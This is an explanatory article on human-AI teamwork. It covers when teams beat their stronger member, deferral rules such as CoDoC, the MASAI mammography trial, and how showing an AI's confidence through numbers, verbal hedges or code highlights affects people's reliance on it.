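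The second result comes from only 171 comparisons, because the other 91% of the data come from experiments that never measured how the AI did alone. Those experiments can show that a writer or programmer does better with a language model than without one, but not whether the person contributed anything.

The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so one can't say that teams have become worse. There is reason to expect it, though, because if the AI improves on a task while people stay the same, the task eventually moves from the group in which people are stronger to the group in which the AI is. If the bird classifier improved from 73% to 95% and the team still scored 90%, the team would go from nine points above its better member to five points below it. To keep up, the participants would have to change how they use the AI. *AutoAnalysis* also found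 that teams outperformed people alone by the most when the AI was the stronger member, so a better AI can increase augmentation and reduce complementarity at the same time.

In the new data, teams also did better relative to their stronger member when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which adds evidence for the suggestion from 2024. Teams had larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. Both are correlations, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns they found may be due to chance.

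The researchers also left nearly all the work to AI agents, which searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and had a model from a different company do the same. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. With a sample this small, up to about one paper in ten could still contain such an error. The checks also didn't cover papers that the agents never found.

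### An experiment in which the team won

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more convincing demonstrations that a person can improve on a language model. The 69 participants played a game, based on real sales data from the retailer H&M, in which they decided each round how many units of a fashion product to order. Unsold stock cost money to store, customers who found the product out of stock didn't come back for it, and some orders arrived late or not at all.

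Each participant played up to three games under different arrangements, assigned at random. In one, they received a recommendation from a conventional algorithm that calculates a target stock level from past demand. In another, they also saw a recommendation, with reasons, from a language model that was given the algorithm's recommendation. In the third, the language model placed the orders and the participant could give it written guidance every four rounds. The researchers also ran the algorithm and the language model without human participants.

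The score is profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over:

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Person with advice from both | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |

People who had advice from both scored about 10% higher than the language model alone or a person alone, whichever did better. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

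Strictly speaking, this isn't complementarity, because nobody played without advice. The algorithm had the lowest score, so its recommendations may have held people back as well as helped them. The experiment does show that people added something to the language model, and that the language model added something to people who already had the algorithm.

#### Averages and individuals

Human-AI teams can score higher on average than either people or the AI alone, even if no team beats its better member. Suppose one player scores 40 alone, another scores 60, and the AI scores 50. When each is paired with the AI, the weaker player copies it and scores 50, while the stronger player ignores it and still scores 60. The teams average 55, compared with 50 for the players alone and 50 for the AI.

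The same objection applies to any experiment that compares group averages, including most of those in the meta-analyses. To address it, Baek and colleagues derived a lower bound on the share of people who really gain. They couldn't observe this directly, since nobody played the same game both with and without the language model. Instead, they took each player who had only the algorithm's advice and gave her the language model's score if that was higher than her own. This is the best she could have done by choosing one or the other. If $F_a(t)$ is the share of these adjusted scores at or below some level $t$, and $F_b(t)$ is the same share among players who had the language model's help, then

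$$P(\text{gain}) \ge \max_t \,[F_a(t) - F_b(t)]$$

For example, if 80% of the adjusted scores but only 20% of the team scores are at or below 0.5, then at least 60% of people must have gained, however one matches the two groups.

The estimates were 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games. Baek and colleagues stress that all the confidence intervals exclude zero, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the largest gap between two such curves can never be negative. With about 20 players in each group, chance would often produce a gap of ten points or more even if nobody gained. The evidence is good for the first game and weaker for the other two. In the second game, the average player did no better than her best alternative, so if some players gained, others lost.

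#### What the people contributed

To see how people helped, the researchers looked at when players departed from the language model's recommendation. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and players ordered more than it recommended. In another game, players ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. Players also tended to depart from the recommendation just after a jump in demand.

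The language model could also do these things, and often did. Baek and colleagues conclude that the players and the model reason in similar ways but make partly different mistakes, which is necessary for a second opinion to be useful. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since it shows where players intervened but not how much each intervention earned.

When players gave the language model occasional guidance, it scored no higher than it did alone. A player who could comment only every four rounds had to foresee problems and put them into words, while a player who approved each order could just change the number. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or more frequent guidance could close the gap. For now, the result is evidence against assuming that a person adds as much by guiding an AI occasionally as by making each decision.

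### Rare errors and the conditions of real work

A reviewer of the 2024 meta-analysis raised a more basic objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that average performance is the wrong thing to measure in high-stakes work. Algorithms may already beat people on average at reading scans or deciding on bail, the reviewer wrote, and we keep people involved because we worry about unusual cases. In software, an error rate of even 0.1% can be crippling. These experiments would not show the benefit of a person who prevents an occasional disaster but does not improve average performance.

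The researchers agreed that this matters, but replied that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They recommended that future studies weight errors by how serious they are. This only partly answers the objection. A hospital that must keep a doctor involved needs to know whether the AI helps her, but comparing average accuracy won't show whether she catches the dangerous errors.

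Experiments of the usual size are unlikely to detect this benefit. If an AI makes a catastrophic error in one case out of 1,000, a random set of 30 cases has only a 3% chance of containing such an error. Thirty was the typical number of cases in the studies that Berger and colleagues examined. Recruiting more participants doesn't help if they all judge the same 30 cases.

People don't necessarily catch rare errors. In 2021, Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested human-AI teams on cases unlike those the AI was trained on, where human judgement might be expected to help most. *Confirmation bias* reports that the teams did no better than the AI alone on any of the three tasks. Unfamiliar cases are not the same as catastrophic ones, but anyone who argues that a human reviewer will prevent disasters needs evidence that the reviewer can recognise them. Planting known errors among ordinary cases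 and counting how many the reviewer finds is one way to get that evidence.

Another reviewer doubted that augmentation should be called synergy, since search engines and word processors also make people better at their work. The researchers, who had called it "weak synergy", changed the name. The distinction matters because a person who improves only by copying a stronger AI provides no check on it.

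Laboratory tasks also remove some of the advantages that people have at work. A participant judging a hotel review sees the same text as the AI, without the extra information that a doctor gets from examining a patient. Such experiments may therefore underestimate what a team could achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, which leaves out some of the cases where working together might matter most.

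Accountability could improve or worsen the results. A participant in an online study loses little by following bad advice, while a doctor may have to defend her decision to a patient or a court. That might make her check more carefully. It might also make her follow the AI because disagreeing with it would be harder to justify, or ignore it because she alone will get the blame.

Field trials avoid some of these problems. Breast-screening trials and the study of AI advice in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya involve real patients and the clinicians responsible for them. But these studies compare care with AI to care without it, so they measure augmentation and don't show how the AI would have done alone.

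## Deciding which cases go to the AI and which to a person

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the person looked at every case. Under a *deferral* rule, the AI hands some cases to a person and settles the rest itself. The AI gives each case an answer and a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the AI's answer takes effect. Otherwise the case goes into a reviewer's queue, and her answer is used instead.

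### When to defer

Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is wrong on a case and $q$ the probability that the reviewer would be. $H$ is the harm of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the AI then costs $pH$ on average, and handing it over costs $qH + c$. So the AI should defer when

$$qH + c < pH, \quad\text{or}\quad p - q > \frac{c}{H}$$

For the insurer in the first section, a mistake costs €500 and a review costs €2, so $c/H$ is 0.004. If the reviewer has a 3% chance of error on every claim, the AI should hand over each claim on which its chance of error is above 3.4%. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right, these are the claims with confidence below 96.6%.

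In practice, reviewers also find some claims harder than others. Suppose the insurer gets 500 claims a day (all numbers invented):

| AI's confidence | Claims a day | AI wrong | Reviewer wrong | Saved per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 400 | 0.5% | 2% | −€9.50 |
| 95% | 60 | 5% | 3% | €8 |
| 80% | 30 | 20% | 6% | €68 |
| 60% | 10 | 40% | 36% | €18 |

The reviewer should see only the 100 claims in the last three rows, which saves the insurer €2,700 a day. If she reviewed all 500, the insurer would lose €3,800 on the first row and be worse off than with no review.

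Suppose she only has time for 30 claims a day. She should take the ones at 80% confidence, which saves €2,040. Starting with the lowest-confidence claims would save only €1,540, because the claims at 60% are hard for her too (maybe the photos of the damage are missing). The daily limit works like a higher price for her time, since the rule would send her the same 30 claims at any review cost between €20 and €70. Claims arrive throughout the day, so the insurer can set such a price from past data instead of waiting until evening to rank them.

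### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence ignores how good the person is at the case. Another approach trains a model to predict both the answer and whether the person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) calls this learning to defer and compares it with rejection learning, in which the model receives the same penalty for passing on a case however good the person is at it. At every rate of deferral, the model that learned to defer was more accurate than the one trained with rejection learning, because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. The best models that learned to defer outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier.

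The training data consist of past cases with the right answer and the person's own answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which decides whether to defer. One way to do this is to give the model an extra label, "defer". Ideally, training would minimise the team's errors directly, but a count of errors changes in jumps, and standard training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. They therefore minimise a substitute, which for each case is

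$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the right label $y$, and $m$ is the person's answer. The factor $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the second term pushes the model to defer only on the kinds of cases the person gets right.

Suppose that among scans that look alike to the model, 60% show a benign lump and 40% a malignant one, and the doctor is right on 75%. The loss is lowest when the three probabilities are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 75, which gives 0.34 for "benign", 0.23 for "malignant" and 0.43 for "defer". The model hands the scan to the doctor because she is more likely to be right (75%) than the model's best guess (60%). This is the earlier rule with no penalty for review. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version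 that adds one penalty when the expert is wrong and another for consulting her.

A model trained this way can differ from the one that is most accurate on its own. Suppose half of the insurer's claims are handwritten and half are long itemised bills, and the reviewer gets 98% of the handwritten claims right but only 60% of the bills. Model A is right on 90% of the handwritten claims and 80% of the bills, and model B on 70% and 95%. Model A is more accurate overall (85% against 82.5%), but if the reviewer takes the handwritten claims, the team scores 89% with model A and 96.5% with model B. Training for the team favours model B because the model's mistakes on claims the reviewer handles don't affect the team's score. This trade-off arises only because a real model has limited data and capacity, so getting better at one kind of claim can make it worse at another.

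Model B is also riskier to use. If the reviewer is ill and nobody replaces her, it gets 30% of the handwritten claims wrong. A successor with different strengths would need a different model, and retraining requires a record of the successor's decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change over time.

### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain the diagnostic program it has bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google that learns when to rely on the program and when to defer to a clinician, without changing the program itself. It learns this from past cases, and for each one it needs the program's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy,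 for example.

The simplest approach would be to try every pair of thresholds and keep the pair that worked best on past cases. With few cancers in the data, however, many pairs tie, and it is a matter of luck which of them works on new patients. CoDoC instead estimates smooth curves for how common each score $z$ is among patients with the disease, $f_1(z)$, and without it, $f_0(z)$, and for how often clinicians are right about each group, $c_1(z)$ and $c_0(z)$. If the program would call a scan healthy, deferring is worthwhile when

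$$\lambda f_1(z)\,c_1(z) > (1-\lambda)\,f_0(z)\,(1-c_0(z))$$

The left side represents the cancers that clinicians would catch, and the right side the healthy people they would recall unnecessarily. The hospital picks $\lambda$, the weight on *sensitivity* (the share of cancers found) relative to *specificity* (the share of healthy people cleared). If the program would call the scan cancerous, deferring to clinicians is worthwhile when the healthy people they would clear outweigh the cancers they would miss.

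Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. With CoDoC sending only some cases to these readers, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, or about 200 fewer false alarms, and sensitivity was slightly higher as well. The clinicians' workload fell by 66%. (The researchers put the drop in false alarms at 25%, but the rates in their table imply about 20%.)

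A version tuned for sensitivity looks less attractive. It detected cancer in about 14 more women (a 3.4 percentage point rise in sensitivity) but raised about 250 more false alarms (a one-point fall in specificity). Its specificity still counted as "non-inferior" because the study's margin allowed a loss of up to five points.

The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them. The researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have helped significantly for the other two.

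Accuracy also depends on whether the AI or the person sees cases first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses of acute respiratory distress syndrome* compared four arrangements for spotting this severe lung condition on X-rays. Accuracy was 0.808 for physicians alone, 0.847 for the AI alone, 0.824 when physicians went first and passed their uncertain cases to the AI, and 0.869 when the AI went first and passed its uncertain cases to physicians. In the AI-first arrangement, the AI could settle up to 79% of cases. The physician-first arrangement probably did worse because physicians kept the cases on which they were confident but wrong. The intervals for the AI-first arrangement and the AI alone overlap, so it is uncertain whether AI-first is more accurate than the AI alone.

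### Prediction sets

The AI and the person can also share the work on each case, instead of dividing the cases between them. The AI rules out the unlikely answers, and the person picks from those that remain, called the *prediction set*. Conformal prediction, the usual method for building this set, controls how often it contains the right answer.

To build sets of diagnoses that contain the right one at least 90% of the time, developers can take, for example, 99 past cases, note the probability the AI assigned to the right diagnosis in each, and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.08, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08. If the AI gives pneumonia 0.55, fluid around the lung 0.30, a collapsed lung 0.10 and a healthy lung 0.05, the doctor chooses among the first three.

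If a doctor must choose from the AI's set of possible answers, the team is right only when the set contains the correct answer and she picks it. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 83% of the time with the AI if 90% of the sets contained the correct answer and she picked it from 92% of those. Raising the coverage from 90% to 99% makes the sets longer, and she may then choose less well.

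The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of patients with common conditions but 40% of those with a rare one. It also holds only if new patients resemble past ones.

### The MASAI trial

The main randomised test of routing by AI is the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists made every decision to clear or recall someone. They saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks highlighting suspicious spots.

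An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gives the results by score for about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer takes about 100 hours in the lowest group and about half an hour in the highest, even with two readers. The trial didn't test letting the AI clear mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 by itself, but doing so would have saved about two thirds of the remaining reading, at the risk of missing up to six cancers.

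The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening doesn't find and which doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table combines their results with counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and from Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

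| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no additional false alarms. This is strong evidence that a screening programme can safely drop the second reader for most women if it uses AI in this way.

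The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University announced 12% fewer with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin.

The AI group also had 420 cancers diagnosed in total, compared with 355 in the other group, although randomisation should make the true numbers about equal. Some of the 65 extra cancers may have been found earlier than they otherwise would have been, which is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion*).

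Routing probably explains why radiologists had less work but not why they found more cancers, since removing second readers can't by itself increase detection. The scores and marks presumably did that. The researchers showed radiologists the scores hoping to make them more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of the others. Radiologists still used their own judgement, recalling only 39% of the women whom the AI had placed in its highest-risk 1%. Two earlier studies that used AI differently found only 4% to 5% more cancers, but they also used different software. MASAI used one AI system, one brand of scanner and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, so other programmes may get different results.

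### When the person decides what to delegate

A person can also choose in advance what to leave to the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues that got easier, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one usually lost five and barred the whole team from that question. Teams couldn't check an AI's answer before it counted, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game.

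Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by keeping them always active, and they got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But their timing was poor: they muted at the best moment in only 9% of cases, too late in 73% and too early in 18%. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average, so a few bad answers could make a team give up on a useful AI. Gor and colleagues also say that the average muting came 3.4 questions early. That can't be right if the figures for early mutings are, because they put the overall average at no more than 1.8 questions early. The gains are also rough estimates, since nobody knows what a person would have answered if the AI had stayed silent.

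In the other part of the game, players gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AIs and then decided. They were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the AIs' answers. This result shows complementarity, because always picking the better of the two AIs' answers would have given 78%. The questions were meant to be hard for people and AIs in different ways, so a gain this large is less likely elsewhere. Players kept 98% of their right answers, but when they were wrong and one of the AIs agreed with them, they failed to switch to the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

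Muting an AI entirely is a crude control, because it may be bad at music questions but good at literature questions. Gor and colleagues recommend letting people switch an AI on or off by topic or difficulty.

### Where routing breaks

The most serious weakness of deferral is that a person never sees the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian screening records. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found (93.5%, up from 87.1%). But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. More than half of the women with interval cancers would therefore have had one reader under the MASAI rule, and might have had none under a rule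 that let the AI clear low scores.

Many of those cancers may have been invisible at the time. But Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so a reader could have caught some of them.

Better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number of cases that need to go to a person. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, used them to detect fluid around the lungs and deferred 36% of patients instead of 69% for the same performance. But they also describe models that gave many patients a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and deferring only the least certain cases would miss those errors.

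An organisation can look for such errors by sending a reviewer a random sample of the cases where the AI was confident. The sample has to be large. If the AI gets 0.5% of its confident answers wrong, a sample of 300 will contain 1.5 errors on average, and none 22% of the time.

Deferral rules also go out of date. The Norwegian comparison shows that a software update can change which cases get the top score, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold may be using a different rule without knowing it. New patients can have a similar effect. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use that scored 0.63 when other researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A threshold on such a score would send many of the wrong patients to a doctor. When the software in MASAI failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. That is a sensible fallback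 for visible failures, but a drifting score is harder to notice than a missing one.

Finally, *people may perform differently when they see only hard cases*. CoDoC estimates clinicians' accuracy from decisions they made on an ordinary mix of patients, but they see a different mix once it is in use. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about one in 200 women under standard screening. Radiologists who expect more cancer may catch more of it and raise more false alarms. A day of difficult scans is also more tiring, and replaying old records can't measure either effect.

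Suppose the insurer's reviewer misjudges 6% of the claims on which the AI is 80% confident when they are mixed with easy ones, but 15% when she sees nothing else. Seeing only these claims would then reduce the savings from her 30 reviews a day from €2,040 to €690. Adding 20 randomly chosen claims from those the AI is confident about would cost about €190 a day, but it would make the mix more normal and give the insurer its random check of the AI's confident answers.

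## Showing how sure the AI is in numbers, words and graphics

A deferral rule uses the AI's confidence score to decide who handles a case. A designer can also show that score to the reviewer, so she knows which answers to doubt. Whether this helps depends on how good the score is, how she reads it, and what she can do about a doubtful answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an AI is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

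To measure miscalibration, researchers often sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $b$, and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

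Suppose an AI answers ten questions and gets eight right. It could come with any of these scores:

| Confidence shown | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% on six right answers, 50% on two right and two wrong ones | 0 | 0.875 |
| 60% on the eight right answers, 50% on the two wrong ones | 0.42 | 1 |

A reviewer can't use the constant 80% to find the two errors, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The score in the last row is badly calibrated, but a reviewer who checks the two answers with the lowest confidence finds both errors. Bad calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past cases, a developer can learn how often answers marked "60%" are correct and relabel them to match, but relabelling a constant score can't make it separate correct answers from errors.

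The AI's overall accuracy, like the constant score, gives users the same number for every answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by always following it. Each extra point of participants' own confidence lowered their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

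### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. For short free-text answers, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was true or false and using the probability of "true".

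Another method is to ask the model how sure it is, and it may reply "80%" or "fairly sure". This works even when a company gives users only the model's text. But Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence is less accurate than confidence read from token probabilities.

A developer can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If nine answers out of ten name the same drug, the confidence is 90%. The developer has to group longer answers by meaning before counting them, and every repetition takes more computation. A model that has learned something false may also repeat it in all ten answers, which would give a confidence of 100%.

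Token probabilities have a different weakness because they measure how predictable the wording is. If a true statement can be phrased well in five ways, each version may get a low probability.

### Confidence as a number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online participants to predict from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers chose this format because people understand frequencies better than probabilities, and they checked that the figures were true.

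When participants weren't shown the AI's confidence, they chose its prediction about equally often at all confidence levels. When they were shown it, they chose the AI's prediction much more often if its confidence was above 80%. This was true even for participants who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction. Showing the AI's confidence therefore made participants' trust follow its reliability, as the designers had hoped, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

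Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the participants and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants mostly agreed with the AI already when it was sure, so extra trust changed little, and their own answers were no better than the AI's when it was unsure. Some participants also knew the person's marital status, which their version of the AI did not use, but this gave them little advantage because that version was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%). There were nine participants in each of the eight versions of the experiment, so a modest gain could also have gone unnoticed.

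An accurate confidence figure improves a decision only if it changes what the reviewer should do. Suppose an AI is sure about half of its cases, and is right on 95% of those and 55% of the rest. A reviewer who would be right on 85% of the first half and 50% of the second should always follow the AI, so the team gets 75% of cases right with or without the figure. A reviewer who would be right on 70% of both halves should follow the AI when it is sure and use her own judgement when it isn't. This raises her team's accuracy from 75%, the best it could do without the figure, to 82.5%.

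Numbers have helped in other experiments. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the AI was. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found the same in 2021 when people classified the sentiment of texts and answered questions. Results are therefore likely to vary with how well the reviewer does on cases where the AI is unsure, which an organisation can measure before it adds a display.

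### Hedging in words

Language models can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. They could also follow its links or search the internet. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. Some participants saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", at the start of half the answers, while others saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

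Participants were right 63.9% of the time when the AI's answers had no hedges, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones, though the difference between impersonal hedges and none could be due to chance. Participants who had no AI were right 74.2% of the time. First-person hedges therefore offset most of the accuracy lost by using a bad AI, but participants would have done at least as well without it.

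Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The benefit must have come from making people more cautious, which pays when the AI is wrong half the time. The next table compares participants' accuracy on plain and hedged answers, in per cent:

| Hedge | AI right: plain | AI right: hedged | AI wrong: plain | AI wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
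| First person | 92.2 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 | 83.1 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding hedges at random helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, a first-person hedge on every answer would lower their accuracy by 2.4 points. These estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason not to put the same disclaimer on every answer. Hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers, which requires a confidence score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

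First-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges). A company that judged the display by user satisfaction might have removed the version that led to the most correct answers. Kim and colleagues warn that, conversely, first-person expressions of confidence might increase over-reliance.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

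| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 percentage points apart, a gap few designers would guess. Some of it may be chance, because every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Designers have to ask readers to find out what a phrase conveys. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset made for this purpose, in which a model wrote answers at several levels of confidence and people annotated them.

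### What readers infer from an answer

Most answers from language models come without a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this by showing them a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asking them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

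The models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, and readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap may be different for current ones.

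Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations from about nine words, which gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, to around a hundred. Readers had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that training models on people's preferences may encourage long and overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer detail.

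They then looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. For these answers, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a simulation based on existing responses, but it suggests that developers could close much of the gap just by matching the wording to the model's confidence.

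Even so, the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. If someone who knows nothing about the subject learns that answer B has only a 40% chance of being right, B is still her best choice, because each of the other three options has a 20% chance.

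A warning that the AI is unsure would be more useful if the person receiving it could do something other than guess, such as look up the answer, ask an expert or decline to decide. A nurse who learns that a suggested dose has a 40% chance of being right can't work out the right dose from that figure, but she can call the pharmacist before giving the drug.

### Highlighting doubtful words and code

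A single score for a 50-line program doesn't show a programmer where to look. Highlighting individual words or symbols could, but only if the highlights fall on the errors. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short coding tasks, each with an AI-written solution that contained mistakes. One task had no highlights, one highlighted tokens with a low probability, and one highlighted tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters in total.

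| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help programmers. The highlights often marked the start of a function or a new variable name, where many choices would have been correct. Programmers finished faster when the highlights marked code that was likely to be edited instead, and there was weaker evidence that these highlights were also faster than none. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

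Programmers were selective about which highlighted tokens they edited. They kept low-probability tokens 74% of the time with highlights and 77% without. They kept tokens marked as likely edits 35% of the time with highlights and 54% without.

However, the researchers found the likely edits by having six other programmers correct each of the same solutions and marking what at least four of them had changed, which is close to having an answer key. The study therefore shows that good highlights could save time, but not that a tool can produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general model on records of programmers' edits.

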